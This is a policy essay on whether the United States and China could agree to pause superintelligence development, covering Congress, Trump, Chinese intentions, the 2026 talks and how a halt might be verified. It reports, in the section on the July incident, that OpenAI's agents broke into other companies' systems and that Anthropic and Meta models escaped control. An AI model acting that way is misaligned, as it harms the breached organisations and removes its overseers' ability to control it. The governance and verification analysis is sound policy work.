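If the danger is great enough, a country may do better to hold back even when its rival races. Carlsmith points out that two rushed projects might be more dangerous than one, because either could go wrong. If both countries finish, with independent risks of 50% and 60%, the chance that both superintelligences turn out safe is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. Racing is then worth 0.15 if the countries share the world, compared with 0.20 for leaving the rival to race alone. Irving's case for a company stopping alone also depends on the danger being very high.

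### What the game leaves out

The example treats each country as one careful decision-maker who chooses once. In reality, a president who goes slowly cannot guarantee that the next one will. Companies race with one another inside each country, and a government can appear to go slowly while running a secret project. Leaders may also care more about their own power than about what happens to everyone else. The 10% risk depends on going slowly for long enough that researchers can make superintelligence much safer, which could take far longer than two governments can keep cooperating.

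Most importantly, the race can stop only if both governments believe in the danger. A leader who sees none will race whatever anyone else does. Under Carlsmith's risk estimates, even a frightened rival that would gladly stop should then race too, because racing is worth 0.35 to it and going slowly only 0.20.

Carlsmith considers this worse than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma because such a leader may not want an agreement at all. Better inspections would not help, and harsher penalties would help only if they outweighed the value of winning. The other side would have to change the leader's mind or wait for a new leader, and it might not have time for either if the deadline were short.

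## Whether the United States would restrain its own companies

Supporters of restraint in the United States would have to persuade or outlast President Trump, who has called fears about AI a "hoax" and whose term runs until January 2029. But most American voters want stricter rules for AI, and the party that won control of Congress in November 2026 plans to write such rules. Some observers conclude that the country is close to restraining its AI companies and one frightening event could be enough. Others think Americans dislike AI but would not give up much to slow it down.

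### The reaction to the July incident

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios. Anthropic and Meta then reviewed their records and reported that their models had escaped control too.

In August, a group of Democratic senators told the Trump administration that it could not "be passive as these capabilities emerge", according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed that powerful models should have a "kill switch".

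In a letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Sanders told Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to pause AI development, and quoted their companies' own promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. In 2025, Meta and OpenAI had each promised to stop if a model became critically dangerous and they lacked adequate safeguards. Sanders argued that the conditions for a pause had been met, and warned that the Senate would act if the companies did nothing.

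On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar announced their bill to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. According to his office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a company that broke the law would face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, so it is not meant to bind only Americans indefinitely.

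*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, could cover more than its name suggests. Its ban extends to systems that someone could easily modify to match people across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that might already include some models on sale.

When the leaders of the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace on 12 September, politicians could no longer treat the idea as a fringe demand. Berkowitz reports that lawmakers were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep Congress in session so they could act on AI. But the companies' appeal gave Johnson a reason to do nothing. "If they want to slow it down, they should," he said, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). He ruled out a moratorium because he thought the United States would lose its edge over China.

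### What Trump says and what his administration has done

On 13 September, Trump acknowledged that AI needed some rules, though he gave no details and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump still opposed slowing AI development after his summit with Xi. On 26 September, just after it ended, he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to an Al Jazeera story that ChinaTechNews republished as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also considers a hoax, and said that a country in the lead should not open up its technology to a rival. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would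 hurt US companies* reports that he also rejected governing AI jointly with Xi. The two leaders had just agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but given these statements, the agreement is weak evidence that Trump would accept limits on development.

The Trump administration has nevertheless restricted American AI when it saw a particular danger. Rep. Lieu said in remarks published by his office that the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because they were so good at hacking. The White House has also written a framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued the administration to obtain the framework's text, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy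 professionals.

In early October, Trump announced that several big developers had agreed to follow safety principles, including independent audits. The agreements set out no consequences for a company that broke them.

Trump has pointed out that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. If an AI system frightened him, he could probably act faster than Congress. But he could lift a restriction as quickly as he imposed it, so companies and foreign governments would have little reason to expect it to last. So far his administration has tested models and limited who could use them, but it has not stopped companies from training new ones.

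### What restraint would cost

Axios estimates that about 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI. If a limit on training cut the value of those shares by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about a tenth. Voters with retirement savings would notice the loss at once but could not see a disaster that the limit had prevented.

Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterm elections, according to Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), attributes the fall partly to fears that the new Congress would slow AI down and partly to doubts that AI spending would pay off. Investors evidently thought restrictions were possible, but their reaction may also have made restrictions less likely by showing politicians the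 kind of losses they could be blamed for.

The companies have their own reasons to keep growing. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, less than two weeks before Amodei published his second essay on pacing (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It now has public shareholders who would lose money if it grew more slowly. OpenAI has put off its own listing, and Altman says the company has too much safety work to do first. The delay is a real sacrifice, but it is temporary, and OpenAI can end it whenever it likes.

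AI companies also help shape the laws that would restrain them. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that in September the developers were already commenting on a Senate draft that the public had not seen. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to favour "meaningful action over policy perfection". A company might say this because it sincerely wanted a law soon, or because it expected a hurried law to be mild.

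Much of the bargaining is over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A weak federal law with strong preemption could leave AI companies freer than they were before. Amodei says he wants federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. A House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has lost the support of some safety advocates and Democrats because it would override state laws on AI development for three years.

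Opponents of regulation also argue that if American models become harder to get, customers may download Chinese open-weight models instead. Even the Democratic senators who wrote to the administration in August, and who want more oversight, worried that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to Chinese models. The argument applies mainly to rules about what companies may sell. If Congress limited the training of future models, customers could keep using the American models they already had, though Chinese developers might catch up.

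### What the midterm elections changed

Democrats will control the House and the Senate from January 2027. They plan bills to require independent testing of advanced AI, to clarify when companies are liable for harm, and to protect consumers from the electricity costs of data centres. They will also run the congressional committees, which can compel executives to testify. Casar has already said that the heads of AI companies should appear under oath.

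AI has become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer to become majority leader, published an AI plan that includes mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Schumer has named electricity costs as one of his priorities.

Few Democrats have gone as far as Sanders. After Axios reported in November that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be released safely, four senators demanded action, but only Sanders called for a pause. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) quotes all four. Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year, and Van Hollen said Congress must step up.

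A Democratic Congress would still face Trump's veto. If every member voted, overriding it would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so many Republicans would have to vote against their president. Ed Mills, who manages policy research at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a law is much more likely than people expect. He told Reuters that a crisis might create enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that Democrats could also attach AI rules to the routine bills Congress must pass each year. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto a bill he needed.

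Some Republicans might be willing to restrain AI companies. Senator Josh Hawley has a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal to test advanced AI. Thom Tillis rejected Trump's description of the danger as a hoax, though he wants industry to take the lead and is retiring. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, spoke at the same event as Sanders in September. An alliance across party lines might agree that AI companies have too much power and still disagree about a treaty with China.

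By early December, Congress had passed none of the main safety bills, and members were preparing for the next session. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a new group of members from both parties who want to regulate AI.

The proposals, including the bills already mentioned, differ greatly in what they would restrain. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* describes a House draft that would require audits. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a draft from Senate negotiators.

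| Proposal | What it would do | What it would mainly affect |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks | Disclosure |
| House discussion draft | Make large developers hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | Compliance with safety plans |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI for risks such as loss of control | Testing |
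| Lieu–Moran bill | Require a kill switch and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Models already running |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Give developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Release |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Pause advanced development and permanently ban superintelligence | Development and release |

Only the last proposal would directly stop companies from building more capable models. In September, Gold's sources thought the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was one that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. Cruz said it dealt with catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. The bill did not pass before the election, even though Thune was the Republican majority leader.

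### Whether voters care enough

In polls, most Americans favour restraint. An AP-NORC survey found that 64% said AI was developing "too fast" (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Eight in ten thought the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a Harvard/Harris poll, 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI (MediaPost, *Poll*, 2026).

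Support for regulating AI crosses party lines. Two-thirds of Americans want more regulation and only 12% want less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) want more. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters also found 61% support among Republicans, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). In that poll, 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, thought Trump's administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough.

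These answers do not show how much people would give up. Somebody who wants companies to meet safety standards may also want AI to keep improving as fast as possible. "Concerned" covers both mild unease and terror. Quinnipiac's Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. A government could respond to the fear of misuse by controlling who can use a model, without limiting how capable developers make it.

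How much voters care about an issue, which political scientists call its salience, can matter more than how many of them agree. Suppose 100,000 people vote in a district and their views match Navigator's findings, so that 66,000 want more regulation and 12,000 want less. If 2% of the first group would change their vote over the issue, a politician who backs a strict law gains 1,320 votes. If 15% of the second group would do so, perhaps because their jobs depend on AI, she loses 1,800. She would then lose 480 votes overall, even though her position is more than five times as popular as its opposite. If 3% rather than 2% of the first group would change their vote, she would gain 180 overall.

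The percentages of people who would switch are invented, but they illustrate why both sides can cite real evidence. Navigator found that Americans increasingly want the president and Congress to prioritise AI, but still rank it behind issues such as inflation and the economy. Smith writes that AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaigns. Even Kokotajlo, who wants a pause as soon as possible, has said that AI is not most Americans' top concern and should not be.

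On the other side, 84% of voters in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said AI threatened American workers, while 60% said the same of illegal immigration, an issue that has decided many votes. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide. Mills reports that it is gaining attention among Democrats ahead of the 2028 presidential election. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible candidate, has proposed his own plan to regulate AI and says voters hate the technology because they fear losing control.

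The two accounts of the campaign are easier to reconcile given what voters were angry about. Superville and Tang describe AI as a major election-year issue mainly because of data centres, which use farmland and water and push up electricity bills. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of all voters and 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centres. A politician could satisfy many of these voters by making companies pay for their own electricity, without stopping them from training more capable models.

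Anger about data centres could still slow the race by accident. Sanders has called for a moratorium on them, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), and companies that could not build enough would have less compute for training. But they might build elsewhere or give training priority over serving customers. Politicians who acted only to lower electricity bills would have little reason to keep limits on data centres if bills fell.

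Public concern about AI can rise quickly, and the people who expect the United States to act are mostly counting on that. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) expected no significant safety legislation or global cooperation before a major incident. The July incident alarmed the people building AI and led to several bills, but Congress did not pass a binding limit on development. The incident did little visible harm to ordinary people, so a worse one might lead Congress to pass such a limit. Widespread job losses might too, though voters who lost their jobs could reasonably demand income support instead of a limit on training.

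### What would count as real willingness

The clearest sign that the United States was willing to restrain its companies would be a law limiting training, with penalties large enough to change their behavior. If the government could only block releases, a developer could still train a dangerous model and use it privately to build the next one. The race would continue inside the companies, and the public would know less about it. Amodei's proposed law would restrict this private use and some training, so Congress could go well beyond most existing bills without adopting Sanders's.

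Even a limit on training might mean little if it was so high that no company expected to reach it. A limit would be more convincing if it forced a leading developer to cancel or delay a planned run, and more convincing still if politicians kept it after share prices fell or a Chinese company released a better model. Support from both parties would also matter, because a halt would have to survive several elections.

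Some evidence should arrive in 2027. If Democrats use their majorities mostly to pass bills about electricity prices, those who think voters' concern is shallow will have been largely right. If Congress sends Trump a binding limit on training and he vetoes it, the race will continue for now, but the votes will show how many members would accept the drawbacks of a limit. A hearing at which executives admit they are frightened would attract more attention than either outcome, but it would not stop anyone from training a model.

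## Whether China would accept limits

American politicians who oppose limits on AI often say that China would never accept the same limits. It is hard to know what Chinese leaders want, because they publish their plans but not the arguments behind them. Some observers think China is racing to build superintelligence and would cheat on any agreement. Others think its leaders mainly want to use AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and are not trying to build superintelligence. Still others think Chinese leaders know their country is behind and would gain from a freeze, but suspect that an American offer of one would be a trick. Each of these views could be partly true, since DeepSeek's engineers, the Ministry of State Security and Xi may not want the same things.

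### Racing, and ready to cheat

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, publicly set the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Some company leaders aim higher. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company wants to build AI as capable as people, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

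Chinese engineers feel the pressure of the race too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes chips run models efficiently. Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within a year, and mourns the loss. But he reasons that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Musk gives much the same reason for taking part. Liu's post is good evidence that Chinese companies are racing, but not that the Chinese government has a plan to reach superintelligence before the Americans.

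There is less evidence about whether China would cheat, because it has never accepted a limit on AI development that it could break. The closest precedent may be the promise Xi and Barack Obama made in 2015 that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. Security researchers saw Chinese break-ins fall sharply, although the fall had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. Like hacking for trade secrets, secret AI development would be tempting because it would be valuable and the culprit could deny it.

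People also cite the smuggling of American chips into China, which Amodei wants the US government to stop. The smugglers' success shows that Chinese companies badly want the chips, and perhaps that Chinese officials don't mind how they get them. It is weaker evidence of whether Beijing would keep a promise of its own, because the smugglers are breaking American rules that Beijing never agreed to and openly opposes.

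### Putting AI to use

Chinese policy documents focus much more on using AI than on building superintelligence. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that China's AI development should be self-reliant and strongly oriented towards applications. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, released that August, aims for AI agents, smart devices and similar applications to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for superintelligence.

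Chinese commentators describe China's success in the same practical terms. East View Press' *ai for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* lists a translation system that supported earthquake relief in Myanmar, software that helps run mines in Thailand, and a weather-warning system that China donated to Djibouti and Mongolia. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 mostly poorer countries at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026.

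China's chip purchases may be better evidence of how its leaders see the AI race than their speeches are. The most advanced American chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had placed few orders for it because it was trying to build its own chip industry, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese leaders expected the race to end in the next year or two, they should want every good chip they could get. Passing up the H200 to help domestic chipmakers makes more sense if they expect a long industrial competition.

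This gives supporters of a halt some encouragement. MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing models and developing specialised systems, so it would leave much of the AI Plus plan intact. But a government that did not take superintelligence seriously would also see little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. Applications are also hard to separate from frontier development, because the same general-purpose model can run a factory, write software and help train its successor. Chinese companies could therefore reach dangerous capabilities while their government was focused mainly on productivity.

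Chinese leaders show some signs of taking the dangers seriously. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must remain under human control, and the minister of state security recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. But neither has proposed building less capable AI, and their statements may partly reflect the government's general desire for control.

### Behind, and suspicious

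It might seem obvious that the country in second place would welcome a freeze, but this depends on whether it is catching up. Suppose China is nine months behind, the middle of Amodei's range, and measure the gap in months of work at today's American pace:

| Chinese progress compared with American | Gap after two years of racing | Gap after a two-year freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Half as fast | 21 months | 9 months |
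| Equally fast | 9 months | 9 months |
| A quarter faster | 3 months | 9 months |

If Chinese developers are moving at half the American speed, a freeze keeps them from falling much further behind. If they are moving faster than the Americans, a freeze takes away most of the ground they would have gained. Parrack's estimate that a leading American developer could do research nearly twice as fast as its Chinese counterpart fits the first case. Sacks and Marcus, who agree on little else, both think China is closing the gap, which fits the second.

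Chinese state media also say China is catching up. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), Chinese experts attribute the American debate about slowing down to anxiety over China's progress. If Xi agrees with them, a freeze will look like a bad deal to him. Bessent thinks China's chips are probably many years behind. If he is right, China has more to gain from a freeze, but Americans who share his view will be less willing to offer one. A freeze is easiest to agree on when both governments worry that they would lose the race, but neither likes to admit this in public. Fear of an accident could persuade a government that expected to win, but only if the fear were strong.

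The experts in Qi's article see little difference between Americans who want to slow AI down and Americans who refuse to, because they think both are trying to contain China. The Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). A few days later, the Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) argued that the American companies wanted to protect their market dominance. Its reporters pointed out that the companies asking for a slowdown were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares.

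The Global Times is more combative than Chinese diplomats usually are, so it is an imperfect guide to what Xi thinks. But Liu, who was giving his own views, also distrusts the American companies. He wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and says he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. The suspicion is partly justified, because Amodei says openly that he wants democracies to stay ahead of China. He may still be right about the danger of going too fast, but a Chinese official has an obvious reason to ask who would benefit from his plan.

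Other Chinese specialists want to cooperate despite the distrust. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. According to a text from the center, one government could mistake a cyberattack involving AI for deliberate escalation by the other, and AI could help small groups make biological weapons. An analyst in China Daily compares such cooperation to the way Washington and Moscow reduced nuclear risks during the Cold War, and calls it "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession. He lists cybercrime, crisis communication and model testing among the subjects for cooperation, but not slowing AI development.

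### What the 2026 talks produced

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the talks produced no major agreement and seemed intended mainly to start a conversation. They then stopped for two years. Trump and Xi agreed to resume them when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

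On 20 September, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that chip export controls were not part of the proposal. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, at the end of which the two governments announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical:

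| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The two texts agree on everything that matters except the name for AI. Only the White House used Trump's preferred term, "superintelligence". The difference probably does no harm while the governments are only talking, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty banning superintelligence, because Trump's use of the word covers chatbots.

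The announcements also left the incident channel vague. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, neither government had said publicly by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The channel's usefulness will depend on these details. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, a prompt warning might convince Beijing that the attack was an accident. But the company would first have to tell its own government, and the warning would have to reach someone in Beijing with the authority to act on it.

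In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could make models safer without slowing anyone down.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, which reports Xi saying that the countries should work together to guard against its safety risks and keep it under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without defining it, but Xinhua mentions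 no guardrails. Xinhua also doesn't mention a session of the new dialogue, so it is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned.

Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, when he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", but later said that no major military operation should be launched without a human. The second version is much weaker, because it would let a commander approve an attack and leave the choice of every target to machines.

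Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions. In November 2024, by contrast, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. Even if both sides keep to the strong version, it restricts only how armies use AI, so developers could go on making AI more capable.

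China and the United States have not agreed to stop or slow the AI race. They have announced no limits on training, computing power or capabilities, no inspections, and no penalties for breaking a promise. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states that the two countries' dialogue carries no commitment to slow down. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, where their officials also have tariffs and an expiring trade truce to settle.

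The talks were still progress. A year earlier, the two governments had no official dialogue on AI, and a halt would be very hard to negotiate without one. Before the September summit, *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (Gewirtz and Sheehan, 2026) had accurately said that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but had plenty to talk about. Julian Gewirtz worked on China policy in the Biden administration, and Matt Sheehan studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment.

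### Chips as leverage and as a grievance

Chinese companies want more computing power, so the United States could offer to relax its chip controls in return for limits on how both countries use that power. Salib argues that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. If China expected to fall further behind without an agreement, it would have more reason to sign one.

The chip controls work as leverage only if the United States is willing to loosen or lift them, and so far it has kept them out of the AI talks. If Beijing expects the United States to go on denying China advanced chips regardless, as Amodei wants, it has little to gain from agreeing to limits.

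Relaxing US export controls on chips would also be risky, because Chinese companies could keep the chips they had already received if the deal collapsed. One answer would be to release chips gradually, and only to data centres that foreign inspectors could visit. China would then have to accept inspections to get the chips, and would lose future deliveries if it cheated.

The leverage may not last. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators say more American controls will only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. The small number of H200 orders suggests that Beijing is willing to accept worse chips for a while to reach self-sufficiency. If Bessent is right that China's chip industry is many years behind, Washington has time to bargain, but its offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve.

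The controls make American talk of a slowdown harder to believe. Amodei asked for both the controls and a slowdown in the same essay, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including on chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. An American official might say the controls were meant to prevent a dangerous race and that a deal could replace them, but a Chinese official could reasonably ask why they were tightened just as talks were starting.

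### "China will never stop"

Many Americans take it as fact that China would keep developing AI whatever the United States did. They point to China's stated ambition to lead, its capable companies, its dismissal of American calls for a slowdown, and the military and economic value of AI. These reasons make it very unlikely that China would stop alone or for nothing in return, but they don't show that it would refuse every offer. The United States has not proposed a halt that would bind both countries and let each check on the other, so nobody knows how China would respond to one.

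China's record on nuclear testing is a reason not to say that it would never accept limits on AI. When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, China did not yet have a bomb. It denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to preserve the monopoly of the countries that had one, and tested its own the following year. Anyone who predicted then that China would never stop testing would have had strong evidence. But in 1996 China signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, even though it had carried out only 45 and the United States more than 1,000. It has not announced a test since, though American officials have accused it of conducting small ones in secret.

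By 1996, China had an arsenal it considered good enough and had just finished a last series of tests. A freeze on AI might therefore appeal to Beijing more if Chinese companies already had models that met the country's needs, as the AI Plus plan implies they soon could. It would appeal less if Chinese leaders thought that superintelligence would matter as much as the bomb had and that the Americans were about to get it. The comparison with nuclear testing also makes an AI agreement look easier than it would be, because another test would have improved China's weapons only somewhat, whereas a secret AI project might give its owner a decisive advantage.

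Beijing has also shown that it will give up money to keep control. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. They then restrained many of the country's biggest technology companies, at an enormous cost to shareholders. Those measures made the companies more obedient to the state and did not help a foreign rival, so they are stronger evidence that Xi can stop a Chinese company than that he would do so as part of a deal with America.

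The strongest evidence against the claim that China will never stop would be a Chinese decision to delay or cancel a large training run, or to accept foreign inspectors at a data centre. A detailed Chinese proposal for equal limits would also count against it, even if Washington rejected the proposal. So would a Chinese slowdown after an American one, although Chinese progress could also slow without any decision in Beijing, because developers there would have weaker American models to learn from. The claim would look much stronger if China refused a fair offer that included chips and inspections, or if spies found a secret data centre after China had signed an agreement. General statements about human control are weak evidence either way, because a government can make them whatever it intends to do.

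A Chinese analyst could make an equally good case that America will never stop. Trump and the speaker of the House have ruled out a halt, and Bessent says American developers must keep their lead. Even if Trump signed an agreement, his successor might abandon it, as Trump abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, to which China was also a party. Americans who think a disaster or an election could change their own country's course should be careful about assuming that China could not change course.

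Each country suspects that warnings about AI are meant to help the other. Trump called warnings that AI threatens humanity a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese state media said Amodei's warnings were meant to help America.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI so highly that aggressive joint action is very difficult. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks they could still make a workable pact, with shared warning signs and brakes that each could enforce. In her view, each would need enough confidence that the other was constrained too, but would not need to trust the other's intentions.

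## Whether a halt could be verified

Unless the two governments trusted each other, each would need a way to verify that the other was keeping the agreement. Under a treaty like MIRI's, inspectors would have to establish where a country's AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether anyone is secretly doing forbidden research.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concluded that governments could eventually build six "largely independent" layers of checks, though much of the technology still had to be built or properly tested. The paper considered rules for projects that use thousands of chips for months, whereas MIRI's proposed treaty would control any cluster of more than 16 chips, which is much harder to check.

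They also warn that a government trying to cheat would choose whichever route inspectors watched least, so even perfect checks inside known data centres would achieve little if the forbidden project was in an unknown one.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think a registry of new chips would already work, since so few companies can make them. Inspectors could occasionally check the locations of a random sample instead of tracking every chip.

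Chips that companies bought before the treaty are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could account for much of the rest but would leave about a million missing. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, and Epoch AI has located the data centres for only 15% of them, although it looked only for large data centres.

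Satellites could find many large data centres without the host country's permission. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. The cooling for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

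Smaller sites still use a lot of electricity. Parshall (2026) calculated in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even 16 chips would draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far less power at night, so a site with its own meter would stand out. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis farms were stealing large amounts of electricity by the early 2010s. The utility cut the thefts by more than 80%, partly by comparing the power it sent down each line with the power that customers' meters recorded.

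A more careful cheat would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or office block that already used much more power. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips in this way, and suggests that inspectors visit some of them at random. If inspectors visit a fraction f of the sites and the project has chips at k of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)<sup>k</sup>

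A secret training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, finished within two years, would need about 130 such sites. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding one if they visited one potential host in 44, or about 5,300 over the two years. Smaller projects are much harder to catch:

| Size of the secret training run | 16-chip sites needed | Visits a year for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | About 1,300 | About 270 |
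| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | About 130 | About 2,600 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 13 | About 24,000 |

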